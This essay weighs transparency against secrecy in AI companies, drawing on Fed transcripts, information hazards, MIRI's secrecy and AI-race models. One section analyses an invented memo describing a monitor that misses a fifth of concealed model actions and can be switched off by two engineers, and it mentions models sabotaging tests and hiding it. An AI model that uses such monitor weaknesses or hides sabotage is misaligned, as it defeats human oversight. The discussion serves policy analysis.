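When presenting their views of the economy, newer members began to use more numbers and cover more varied topics than their experienced colleagues, which suggests that they prepared better. In the policy discussion, they asked fewer questions, kept to fewer topics and used language that suggested less dissent. The evidence on dissent is the weakest, because Hansen and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between newer and more experienced members when they used Meade and Stasavage's simpler measure.

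Hansen and colleagues weighed better preparation against conformity by measuring how much the topics one member raised turned up later in what others said. By this measure, newer members gained influence, including over Greenspan. They concluded that better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity, but acknowledged that this doesn't show the committee made better decisions.

Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, estimated how expecting publication affected members' recommendations at 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. They used a model of how members balance their policy views, private information and reputations. They also found that disagreement fell after 1993, but they estimate that members were more likely overall to recommend the right policy when they expected publication, although the effect was positive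 in recessions and negative in booms. The main benefit came from members suppressing their leanings towards high or low interest rates to look competent and unbiased, so some of the lost dissent may have been bias. This estimate depends heavily on the model, because nobody can directly observe which interest rate would have been right.

### From central bankers to AI companies

Like the committee, the leaders of an AI company are a small group of experts, often with one dominant person, who make technical judgements under great uncertainty and care what other experts think of them. A junior researcher probably has at least as much reason as a new committee member to avoid looking foolish.

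But AI companies could escape scrutiny more easily than the committee, which met on a regular schedule and tried to follow the spirit of an open-government law that discouraged members from meeting as a group beforehand. An AI company can make decisions in informal conversations. Its employees also have more to lose by speaking openly. A company can dismiss a researcher at short notice, while a full term as a governor lasts fourteen years, and the researcher may own shares that would lose value if the public learned of her doubts. Rivals would study a company's transcripts for technical secrets, which would give staff a commercial reason to say less.

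The five-year delay gave committee members some protection, and if they still conformed, people who expected publication next month might conform even more. But a five-year-old transcript from an AI company would come too late to influence most of the decisions it described.

Publication could also lead people to exaggerate their disagreements instead of conforming. Hansen and colleagues note that in some theories, experts who know their own ability do this to look clever. A researcher who is already famous for warning about AI might play to the audience for those warnings.

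AI companies may have more to gain from better preparation than the Fed did. Staff already gave the Fed's committee members detailed forecasts and policy options before every meeting. But METR's reviewers found large gaps in Anthropic's written case that its models were safe, even though the company had prepared it for outside readers. If executives had to publish their reasons, they might at least notice when they hadn't worked them out.

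The Bank of England has tried to get its rate-setters to prepare for meetings without making them conform. They came to debate freely on one day and read out prepared explanations of their positions on the next. In 2015 the bank committed to publishing transcripts of only the second day, eight years after each meeting. Hansen and colleagues think publishing the second day carries little risk, because members have done their thinking by then. Similarly, an AI company could publish each leader's written reasons, including dissents, and keep the earlier argument private. Readers would then not see the half-formed doubts that people dropped along the way, some of which may have been correct.

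### Reasons that outsiders can follow

Written reasons can mislead even when nobody is hiding a doubt. In *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2022), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that experts often rely on judgement that takes years of training to acquire, and can't fully explain it to people without that training. If they must justify themselves to the public, they may invent reasons that outsiders will accept, which is dishonest, or make only decisions they can justify to outsiders, which wastes their expertise.

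An experienced researcher may distrust a model because its answers seem subtly evasive, even though it passes every test. If the company would have to defend a costly delay in public, executives may rely on the test scores instead.

Hansen and colleagues treat the increased use of numbers in the Fed's transcripts as a sign of preparation, but Nguyen's argument suggests that members may also have chosen numbers because they look respectable in print. The growing influence of newer members is some evidence that they had learned something useful, though everyone may still have moved towards topics that were easier to defend.

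Still, a judgement that an expert can't explain may be wrong, and executives who want to release a model on time may be too quick to trust intuitions that favour release. Requiring them to explain their reasoning is one of the few ways to check it. The problem Nguyen describes is also smaller when the readers are experts, because an outside safety researcher can make much more of a hunch about evasive answers than most newspaper readers can.

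### Disclosure by lawsuit

A lawsuit can expose reasoning that a group never expected outsiders to see. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, which launched in 2015, and put $38 million into it in its first years. He later accused Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back, according to PBS's *Jury sides with OpenAI*.

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, and it responded by publishing some of the founders' emails. In January 2016, a few weeks after OpenAI launched, the founders discussed an essay by Scott Alexander about whether AI should be open. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, wrote that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI. To him, the "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything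 was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup" to the email.

People who joined OpenAI because of its openness would have wanted to know this at the time. The email also contains a serious argument for secrecy. Sutskever worried that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything could help an unscrupulous person with enough computing power build the unsafe kind. OpenAI could have made this argument publicly in 2016, and outsiders could have debated it before the company became less open.

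Court filings later revealed some of Brockman's private notes. In late 2017 he worried that telling Musk they were committed to the non-profit would turn out to be a lie if they became a for-profit a few months later. OpenAI said Musk's side had quoted the notes out of context.

The trial didn't settle whether the founders had broken their promises, because the jury didn't rule on the merits of Musk's complaint (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026). In May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and threw out the case (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal (DW).

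There seems to be no good evidence yet on whether this case has led people at AI companies to write less down. Such evidence would be hard to find, because nobody can count the emails people decided not to send. But lawsuits have probably had this effect at Google. When Judge Amit Mehta ruled against the company in an antitrust case in 2024, he remarked on "the lengths to which Google goes to avoid creating a paper trail". Google had deleted many employee chats after a day by default and had trained staff to avoid certain words. It was worried about competition law rather than AI safety, but a company with these habits would also leave fewer records of its decisions about AI.

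Lawsuits probably discourage candour more than the Fed's publication rule does. The Fed publishes nearly everything after a known delay, so members know what to expect and readers can see each remark in context. In a lawsuit, lawyers for each side search years of messages for the most damaging lines, and an employee who wrote down her doubts gives the lawyers more to quote than a colleague who wrote nothing. If employees write less as a result, the company suffers too, because new staff can't find out why their predecessors made a decision or whether anyone objected.

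## Information hazards in strategic reasoning

Some of an AI company's candid internal writing might be dangerous to publish. A research memo could help a rival train a more powerful model, and a frank list of weak safeguards could help someone get past them. Companies often give reasons like these for keeping their thinking private, and the reasons are sometimes sound.

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that true information will harm anyone, including people who deserve little sympathy. He notes that a criminal faces one when the police might learn his location. A company can therefore use the term truthfully when only its market share is at risk. Bostrom catalogued these hazards but didn't assess how common the harms are or whether they outweigh the benefits of openness.

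### Bostrom's catalogue

He distinguishes six "modes", or ways in which information can carry a risk:

- A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, without the details. Once a capable physicist has the idea of using fission to make a bomb, he can work out much of the rest. Merely showing that something is possible can help too.
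- An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something people already know. An attacker has countless ways of doing harm to choose from, and a lively public discussion of one of them saves him the search.
- A template hazard comes from giving people an example to copy. It may be a bad role model, or a way of organising a company that a competitor can imitate.
- A signalling hazard comes from what a message reveals about its sender. Good academics may avoid a subject that attracts cranks, for fear of looking like cranks themselves.
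- An evocation hazard comes from the way somebody presents the information. A vivid description can stir up reactions that dry prose would not.

Bostrom also sorts hazards by their effects. An enemy hazard strengthens an enemy, such as a burglar who learns when a family will be home. A competitiveness hazard strengthens a competitor who may mean no harm, such as a job applicant who gets the job by knowing more than the others. A commitment hazard arises when learning something makes it harder to commit credibly to a course of action. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who puts on a blindfold can no longer judge when to swerve, so his opponent would be wise to give way.

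### One memo, five lines

Suppose the executives of an invented company called Larkspur send their board this memo:

1. There is a 60% chance that our models will do most of our research by next autumn.
2. Our most promising direction is a way for models to set and mark their own training exercises. In small trials it halved the computing power we needed.
3. Our safeguards are weak. The monitor misses a fifth of the concealed actions in our tests, mostly in jobs that run longer than a day, and two engineers can switch it off without telling anyone.
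4. We will pause training if a model sabotages our tests and hides it, unless Brightwater is less than three months behind us.
5. Brightwater is about four months behind us and would not pause if we did.

The forecast is mainly an attention hazard, because readers who had thought automated research was far off may start working on it, even though the forecast gives them no method. It is also a competitiveness hazard, since Brightwater would learn that it has less time than it thought. Larkspur has seen its own unreleased models, so rivals would learn more from its forecast than from another think tank's guess. But governments and workers need this warning more than anything else in the memo, and similar forecasts are already common. Larkspur could publish the date and the probability and keep the measurements behind them private, though readers would then have less reason to believe the forecast.

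The research direction is an idea hazard. A competitor with enough computing power might need only the general idea, and the trial result would assure it that the work was worth doing. Larkspur has a good case for withholding this line. Outsiders can judge its decisions about risk without knowing the method, as long as Larkspur tells them that it expects training to become much cheaper and whether the method makes models harder to monitor.

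The list of weak safeguards combines a data hazard with an enemy hazard. A spy or a criminal would like to know about the long jobs and the two engineers. The details could also reach a misaligned model, because companies train models on text from the internet, and a later model could learn which of its actions the monitor tends to miss. But the public needs to know the overall failure rate. Larkspur could publish that figure now and the details once it has fixed the problems, as people who find flaws in software often do. The list would also make Larkspur look careless, which is a signalling hazard for the company but a reason to publish for everyone else.

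Larkspur could publish its condition for pausing in full, apart from the test questions, which it would need to keep out of its models' training data. The condition contains almost nothing an attacker could use, and publishing it would strengthen the promise, because critics could hold Larkspur to it. The commitment hazard comes from what Larkspur itself knows. Executives who track Brightwater's progress will notice when the gap falls below three months, which will give them an excuse to carry on. If they had never estimated the gap, they might have promised to pause without exceptions, and people would have had more reason to believe them.

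The remark about Brightwater may reveal that Larkspur has a source there, which is a signalling hazard. It is also a template hazard, because any company can copy the reasoning that it needn't stop if its rival wouldn't. If the executives had written that Brightwater would gamble with the lives of everyone's children, that would have added an evocation hazard. Larkspur could leave out the estimate of four months and still publish its belief that Brightwater wouldn't pause, which would give Brightwater a chance to deny it.

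So only the research direction and the details of the weak safeguards would put the public in much danger. The other lines mainly expose Larkspur to competition or criticism. A real memo would be harder to sort because executives may mix a forecast, a method and a weakness in one sentence. Whoever separates them has to understand both the technology and the people who might misuse it.

### Two scenarios that powerful people read

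Experts can often tell whether a recipe would work, but it is much harder to tell how much harm comes from drawing attention to an idea. Two well-known pieces of published strategic reasoning allow a rough test of this harm.

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that forecast AGI by about 2027, warned that China could easily steal American labs' secrets, and predicted that the US government would end up running an AGI project. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and four co-authors, including Scott Alexander, published *AI 2027*. In this story, a fictional American company automates its own research, China steals the company's model, and in one of the two endings AI kills everyone. Both works resemble Larkspur's forecast and its remark about a rival, but neither contains anything like its research direction, so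 any harm they did probably came from drawing attention. *AI 2027* is a vivid story, so any harm it did may also have come through evocation.

At least one company seems to have treated a forecast about AGI as a secret. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) reports that OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner "allegedly for leaking sensitive information", after he had criticised its security in an internal memo. Aschenbrenner says that when he asked what was sensitive in the document he had shared, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He published much the same forecast a few months later.

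Ivanka Trump recommended Aschenbrenner's essay in September 2024. That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Harris and Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, write that people in Silicon Valley had discussed such a project for years and that the idea "hit the mainstream" with the essay. Their account fits Bostrom's description of an attention hazard well, because the essay drew attention to an idea that was already known. But they don't claim that the commission got the idea from Aschenbrenner. The commission may have arrived at it independently, since its job is to assess risks from China and ChatGPT had made AI a national concern long before the essay came out.

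Even if the essay did lead to the recommendation, Aschenbrenner would probably not call this a hazard, because he expected a government project and thought the country should prepare for one. People who fear a race to AGI would consider the same outcome harmful. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an order that compared it to the Manhattan Project, but the mission's purpose is to use AI in scientific research, not to build AGI.

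*AI 2027* is a better test, because it was written to warn against a race. Axios' *First look* reports that Vice President JD Vance read it. In an interview in May 2025, Vance was unsure whether the United States could pause AI development, because China might carry on and leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. If he got this idea from *AI 2027*, the warning backfired badly. But he had already told a summit in Paris in February, two months before *AI 2027* appeared, that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. By July 2026, Axios described the administration as having just come round to AI safety. *AI 2027* may deserve some credit for this, but officials could also see for themselves that AI systems had become far more capable.

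Money is easier to trace. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund named after his essay, and by 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion. Investors surely gave him some of this because of his writing. But the sum is small compared with what the largest technology companies were spending on data centres, and he had no influence on most of those plans.

So published strategic reasoning can quickly reach powerful people, but the evidence that these two works did harm is weak. Keeping them secret would have hidden little, since their forecasts rested largely on public trends. Kokotajlo, at least, still favors openness. In July 2026 he and five colleagues proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, under an agreement in which the United States and China could verify that the other was slowing down. He told Axios that AI companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights",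 which would include Larkspur's research direction. Publishing that direction might be safe if an agreement stopped other companies from rushing to use it, but without one his rule seems to call for too much disclosure.

### What silence gives away

Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary may take the effort to hide it as a sign that it is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by a former British intelligence officer, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

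If Larkspur published its memo with the research direction blacked out, Brightwater would learn that Larkspur had found something worth hiding. Harris and Harris faced this problem with their own report, where they replaced some passages with asterisks and randomised the length of the gaps so that readers couldn't tell how much was missing. But one gap comes right after the words "AI-powered denial capabilities", so readers still know roughly what it is about. A company would give away less by leaving its research methods out of every document it published, because no single omission would then stand out.

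Physicists ran into both kinds of trouble with nuclear fission. Early in 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, feared that Germany might build a bomb. A chain reaction in uranium would work only if each fission released enough neutrons to cause more fissions, so Szilard urged colleagues in New York and Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris not to publish measurements of how many were released. Joliot-Curie's team published anyway, in March and April, and the groups in New York then published too. Before the end of April, two German scientists, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, had told the War Office in Berlin that recent discoveries might lead to an explosive far more powerful than any known.

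Secrecy worked better the following year. Enrico Fermi found that graphite absorbed few enough neutrons to be useful in a reactor, and at Szilard's urging he kept the measurement secret. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested graphite that was probably impure and found that it absorbed too many, so German physicists relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much Fermi's secrecy mattered, because some German scientists suspected the impurities and the army may have rejected pure graphite as too expensive.

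By 1942 American scientists had begun to hold back papers on fission. Early that year Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals for responses to a discovery he had made about uranium. He found none, and he noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge the Soviet Union to build one. The Soviet project began within a year, though his letter may not have been decisive, since Soviet spies had already obtained British reports on the bomb.

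Flyorov could infer so much from the silence because physicists had previously published almost everything. An AI company that has never described its research directions reveals little by keeping quiet about the next one. But if a company published a forecast every quarter and then stopped, its rivals might learn more from the missing forecast than from any earlier one.

Espionage also weakens the case for secrecy. Harris and Harris think China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab, and that it may sometimes know more about OpenAI's advances than the US government does. Much of their evidence comes from unnamed insiders, so outsiders can't easily weigh it. But if they are right, Larkspur can keep its research direction from the public and perhaps from Brightwater, but not from the foreign government that worries it most.

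### Behind closed doors at MIRI

The person who knows a secret is usually the one who decides whether it is too dangerous to publish. MIRI, for example, began keeping most of its research private in 2018. But in 2022, while it was still doing so, its leaders challenged AI companies, through their colleague Rob Bensinger, to publish their plans.

In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018) wrote that MIRI would keep most results internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about what it means to aim a powerful AI system at a goal, and Soares feared that the same insights might help people build such systems. He gave two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks rounding errors, which makes calculations more reliable but no faster, so its discoverer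 could safely share it with everyone. Probability theory can't recognise a picture of a cat by itself, but it was central to discovering methods that can. Soares thought researchers couldn't predict which kind of insight they would find and might take a long time to see where one led, so he favoured potentially very long delays before publication.

He also made a version of the candour argument. Some researchers had been avoiding ideas because they hadn't yet worked out whether they were dangerous. They reported thinking more freely in private, knowing that nothing would get out soon. This is weaker evidence than the Federal Reserve's transcripts because it relies on people's impressions of their own thinking, but it is plausible. Soares doubted that outsiders would miss much. He thought most physicists could ignore Michael Faraday's laboratory journals and wait for James Clerk Maxwell to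 turn them into equations.

Soares expected the secrecy rule to make it substantially harder for MIRI to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism from researchers elsewhere. Because he published all this, people could debate the rule without seeing the secrets, which is much of what Thompson asks of governments.

Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, gave a much darker account in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). (CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality, a closely connected organisation that taught reasoning skills.) She wrote that MIRI had told researchers not even to ask each other what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. When she wanted to write a blog post estimating when AI would arrive, people discouraged her on the grounds that a real conversation about the question would make AI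 come sooner.

Taylor left before Soares announced the policy, so she was describing an earlier stage of MIRI's secrecy. Soares defended secrecy about technical insights, but in Taylor's account the same fear also discouraged people from publishing forecasts. Forecasts are strategic reasoning, and the public has far more use for them than for technical insights.

Taylor had a psychotic episode in October 2017. She thinks one contributing factor was that people around her took seriously the idea that a blog post could help destroy the world. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied that she had left out the influence of a group of MIRI's critics, and he put much more of the blame on that group. Taylor rejected this in *Occupational Infohazards* (2021). Readers who weren't there can't determine what caused her illness.

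Others defended the secrecy itself, arguing that armies and intelligence agencies routinely keep secrets from their own staff, and that an organisation that waits until it has a dangerous secret to make rules may be too late. These are good arguments for some rules, but they don't justify a ban on asking. MIRI could have let people say that they were working on something secret without saying what, which would have protected the ideas about as well.

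### Claims that nobody outside can test

In her follow-up, Taylor objected that the information she needed to judge whether the secrecy was necessary "was itself hidden by these practices". The same objection applies to AI companies, and outsiders are in a worse position than Taylor, who was an employee. When a group says an idea is too dangerous to share, outsiders can't tell whether it has made a dangerous discovery, honestly overestimated the danger, or discovered nothing and would rather not admit it. Scientists usually settle disagreements by showing each other the evidence, but here doing so might cause harm.

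Sometimes people can check afterwards whether an idea was dangerous to publish. In 2016 MIRI published a theory called logical induction, which describes how to assign sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member whom Soares quotes, recalled that the group had "tried paranoidly" to make sure the theory wasn't dangerous before releasing it. Two years later, Soares observed that machine learning researchers weren't using it, so the danger seems to have been small. But this is hardly a fair sample of MIRI's secrets, since MIRI released the ones it thought safe.

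In late 2020 MIRI reported limited progress on its private research. Its donors had little way of finding this out for themselves. Later, some researchers who worked with Soares also kept his ideas private because they feared that his way of thinking would spread to OpenAI and speed up its work. One of them has since concluded that they lacked evidence for this fear and should have shared more.

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* then announced that its top priority was now public communication and policy change. Its leaders had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. By December, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier research. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a bestselling book,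 *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI became more open because it had a new goal, and it couldn't persuade legislators with arguments it kept secret. It wasn't admitting that its earlier secrecy had been a mistake. In a fundraising appeal after the book, MIRI acknowledged that outsiders still couldn't easily evaluate its future projects, this time because they were so different from anything it had tried.

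Public warnings also carry an attention hazard. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, by getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind to find funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but he was in a good position to know why people started OpenAI, so his claim is better evidence for an attention hazard than anything known about *AI 2027*. If he was right, MIRI's circle sped up AI more through its public arguments than through any technical insight it might have leaked. The same arguments also led many people to work on safety, and nobody knows which effect was larger.

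### Twenty people with one secret

Usually several people are in a position to release a secret. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, worked out what happens if each of them acts on his or her own judgement. Suppose that publishing something would do more harm than good, and that each of N people has an independent chance p of wrongly thinking otherwise and publishing it. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

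P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If 20 people know the secret and each has a 5% chance of making this mistake, the chance of release is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Even if they are all well-meaning and sensible, the most optimistic of them decides for everybody. The same arithmetic is a reason to have many readers look for a flaw in a safety case.

The name "unilateralist's curse" is a play on the winner's curse. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, because everyone else thought the item was worth less. Similarly, someone who is alone in wanting to publish a secret should wonder why the others don't. Szilard's first attempt at secrecy failed this way when Joliot-Curie's team decided publication was acceptable and the others gave up.

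Bostrom and colleagues discuss a related case. In the late 1970s, staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out how a hydrogen bomb works and published it. Perhaps only four governments had known, and each had chosen to keep it secret. The US government had gone to court to stop the article, and the lawsuit made it famous. The staff believed that nuclear secrecy let a small elite decide policy without enough public scrutiny, and that ending this was worth the risk of helping other countries get the bomb. Bostrom and colleagues thought it might be too soon to say whether the staff were wrong. But the magazine was objecting to secrecy about the reasoning behind nuclear policy, and it published the workings of the bomb instead. Publishing the government's reasons for its policy would have served public debate better and helped fewer bomb-makers.

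*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* observes that people tend to mention the curse when they want to stop somebody else from doing something. A strong norm against acting alone would also discourage whistleblowers. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* adds that the curse doesn't affect everyone equally, because people who know about it can allow for it. Bostrom and colleagues' calculations support this. In one version of their model, estimates of an action's value are typically wrong by about 1. If only one person could take the action, she should do so if her estimate is above 0, but if four people could take it, each should wait for an estimate above 1.

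The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse, when any one person can block an action. If a company gives each of 20 people a veto over publication, and each has an independent 5% chance of seeing a danger that isn't there, a harmless and useful document has a 64% chance of staying secret. Reviewers will probably be more cautious than this, because a lawyer may lose her job for approving a harmful document, but nobody will blame her for blocking a useful one. A company can have both problems if its approval process blocks harmless documents and an angry employee leaks a dangerous one.

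Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who share a secret should first share their reasons with each other. If they still disagree, each should accept the group's decision, even if they think it is wrong. Letting the tallest person decide would also remove the bias towards acting, but people are unlikely to adopt that rule. Bostrom and colleagues prefer deferring to laws and established institutions. Their advice assumes that everyone in the group is acting for the common good, whereas an employee at Larkspur would be deferring to executives who profit from the secrecy.

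Written rules can make these judgements less personal. The AI company Conjecture published its internal policy on information hazards after taking comments from outsiders, including Yudkowsky, Kokotajlo and Evan Hubinger. They could look for faults in the policy without seeing any secrets. In biosecurity, *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack* criticises a "self-amplifying reticence" that drives people away from important discussions. If newcomers hear only that some subjects are dangerous, they avoid those subjects and never learn where the limits are. The essay proposes a manual with clearer guidance and a hotline for texting questions to a trusted person.

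An employee who is thinking of leaking the Larkspur memo could use the unilateralist's curse to check her own judgment. If 19 colleagues have read the same memo, have nothing to lose by speaking and still believe that publishing it would be dangerous, she should take their view seriously. But if they own shares in Larkspur, or have signed agreements like the ones OpenAI used to give departing staff, she can learn very little about the danger from their silence.

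## Does disclosure make an AI race more dangerous?

If Larkspur's memo leaked, its rival Brightwater could copy the cheaper training method and catch up. Brightwater would also learn that it was only about four months behind, and might cut its safety tests to get ahead. Larkspur would expect this and cut its own tests. Copying is the main competitive risk in the memo, and Larkspur can largely prevent it by keeping its methods private. It is harder to stop rivals from hurrying, because a forecast or a few test scores may be enough to show them how close the race is.

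### Two teams and one prize

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used a simple model to argue that an AI race is more dangerous when developers know more about each other's progress. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be any number from 0 to a maximum called µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winner's level of safety, and if the AI doesn't work it causes a disaster, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of disaster.

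A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the enmity between the teams. At enmity 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at enmity 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A team can gain at most 1 point in the race by dropping all its precautions, so if the maximum skill µ is large, skill usually decides the winner and dropping precautions helps less.

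Armstrong and colleagues looked for equilibria, in which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety. Suppose µ is 2, enmity is 1, Larkspur's capability is 1.5, and Brightwater's is 1.3.

If both companies know both numbers, Larkspur could lose by choosing a safety level like 0.5. Brightwater could then win with a level just under 0.3, and it would rather take a 30% chance of success than let Larkspur win. So Larkspur cuts its safety level to 0.2. Brightwater could beat that only by dropping all its precautions, which would make disaster certain, so Larkspur wins with an 80% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

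If each company knows only its own capability, a strong company expects to win anyway and has more to lose from a disaster, so it takes more care. With two companies, each one's safety level is its capability divided by one plus the enmity, so Larkspur chooses 0.75 and Brightwater 0.65. Larkspur still wins, but the chance of disaster is only 25%. If neither company knew even its own capability, both would choose complete safety.

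Now suppose Brightwater's capability is only 0.4. If Larkspur knows this, it can afford complete safety. If it doesn't, it still chooses 0.75 and runs a 25% risk for nothing. So publishing capabilities makes a close race more dangerous and a lopsided one safer. Averaged over all the capabilities that two teams might have, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| µ | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
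|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities, including their own. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation, since nobody knew how hard it was to build AI. But companies now test their models constantly, so the realistic choice is between the last two columns. Publishing capabilities raises the risk when µ is 2, but when µ is 1 it makes no difference at full enmity and lowers the risk at half enmity. The effect depends on µ because the two conditions lead teams to take risks in different situations. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, and the winner is weak only if every team is. A leader that knows every team's capability takes risks when a rival is close. As µ grows, it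 becomes rare for both teams to be weak, but close races remain fairly common.

### How much a small lead is worth

In this model the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. They imagined two states competing to build a dangerous military technology, and gave the state with the higher score this chance of winning:

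P = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

Here m is the decisiveness of the race. If one state leads by 0.2, it has a 55% chance of winning when m is 1 and an 88% chance when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the leader is certain to win, as in the older model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that publishing capabilities has two opposing effects. States that learn they are far apart compete less, but those that learn they are close cut safety drastically. The first effect is stronger when a small lead barely changes the odds of winning, because a state then gains little by cutting corners. Public information was less risky than private information except in highly decisive races, where a small lead changes the odds a lot.

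It isn't clear how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be highly decisive when the technology improves on an existing one and people know which steps will work. This describes much of recent AI development, in which more computing power has fairly reliably produced better models. A company whose AI does its research might also turn a lead of a few weeks into a much longer one. But rivals have often caught up with a leader within months. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, warns that the word "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line. Disclosing capabilities is probably safer while companies believe there is no finish line, and would become more dangerous if they decided that the next few weeks would settle the race.

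Ignorance can also make people hurry. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Manhattan Project favoured speed over safety partly because Americans didn't know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. But better information doesn't always slow people down. By the end of 1944 American investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, and the project carried on.

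People who are behind may also gamble instead of giving up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. A laboratory game is weak evidence about chief executives, but it is a reason to doubt that a company will relax when it learns a rival is far ahead.

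### Seeing whether a rival has slowed down

In both models, teams choose their level of safety once and can't respond to their rivals, whereas real companies can change their plans every week. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking companies that can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the companies' top speed. If the leading company gets ahead of safety research, a disaster may happen at any moment and end both companies' profits. The companies can avoid this by pacing, which means advancing only as fast as safety research does.

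If the risk is low, pacing can't last, because each company earns more by racing no matter what the other does. If the risk is high enough, pacing can last even when the companies hide their progress. In between, either racing or pacing can be stable, and each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

Secrecy matters most in this middle range. Suppose safety research advances at half the companies' top speed and new capabilities stay hidden for six months. A company that secretly starts racing gains a lead equal to three months of progress at top speed before its rival notices. The rival can then start racing too, but it may never catch up. The longer the delay, the more tempting it is to cheat, and beyond a certain length pacing breaks down. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to embedded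 evaluators.

Information that would make a close race more dangerous can also help companies avoid racing, if they want to slow down and can respond to each other. Two companies that have agreed to slow down can use frequent reports on their capabilities to check that each is keeping its word. If neither intends to slow down, they will mainly use the same reports to judge when to hurry.

### Methods, safety techniques and goals

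Bostrom's 2017 paper on openness explains why AI developers hurry when they can copy each other's work. If every developer has the same algorithms and source code, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them can stay near the front. The leader then can't pause without losing its place. Bostrom imagines that a finished AI system needs another six months of work to make it safe. A company with a year's lead could do that work and stay ahead, but a company with a month's lead would be overtaken by a less careful competitor. A close race also rules out precautions that make a system less useful, such as one that makes it run a hundred times slower.

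The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues suggest that an extra competitor can add more risk than extra information. With a µ of 2 and full enmity, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from 33% to 50% if teams know only their own capabilities, and from 42% to 53% if they know each other's. Publishing capabilities adds nine percentage points when there are two teams, but only three points when there are three. If these results hold for real companies, a company should worry more about releasing a method that lets new rivals join the race than about disclosing how good its models are.

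Bostrom thought openness about science and code might do little harm if advanced AI was still far off, because the ideas would spread anyway before the final stage. That argument was easier to make in 2017 than it is now, when companies report that AI is speeding up their own research.

Besides openness about safety techniques, he welcomed openness about goals, partly because companies that expect to benefit from a rival's success have less reason to sacrifice safety to beat it. The model represents this as lower enmity. With two teams and a µ of 2, publishing capabilities at full enmity raises the chance of disaster from 33% to 42%. But if the companies also learned enough about each other's goals to halve the enmity, the chance would fall to 23%.

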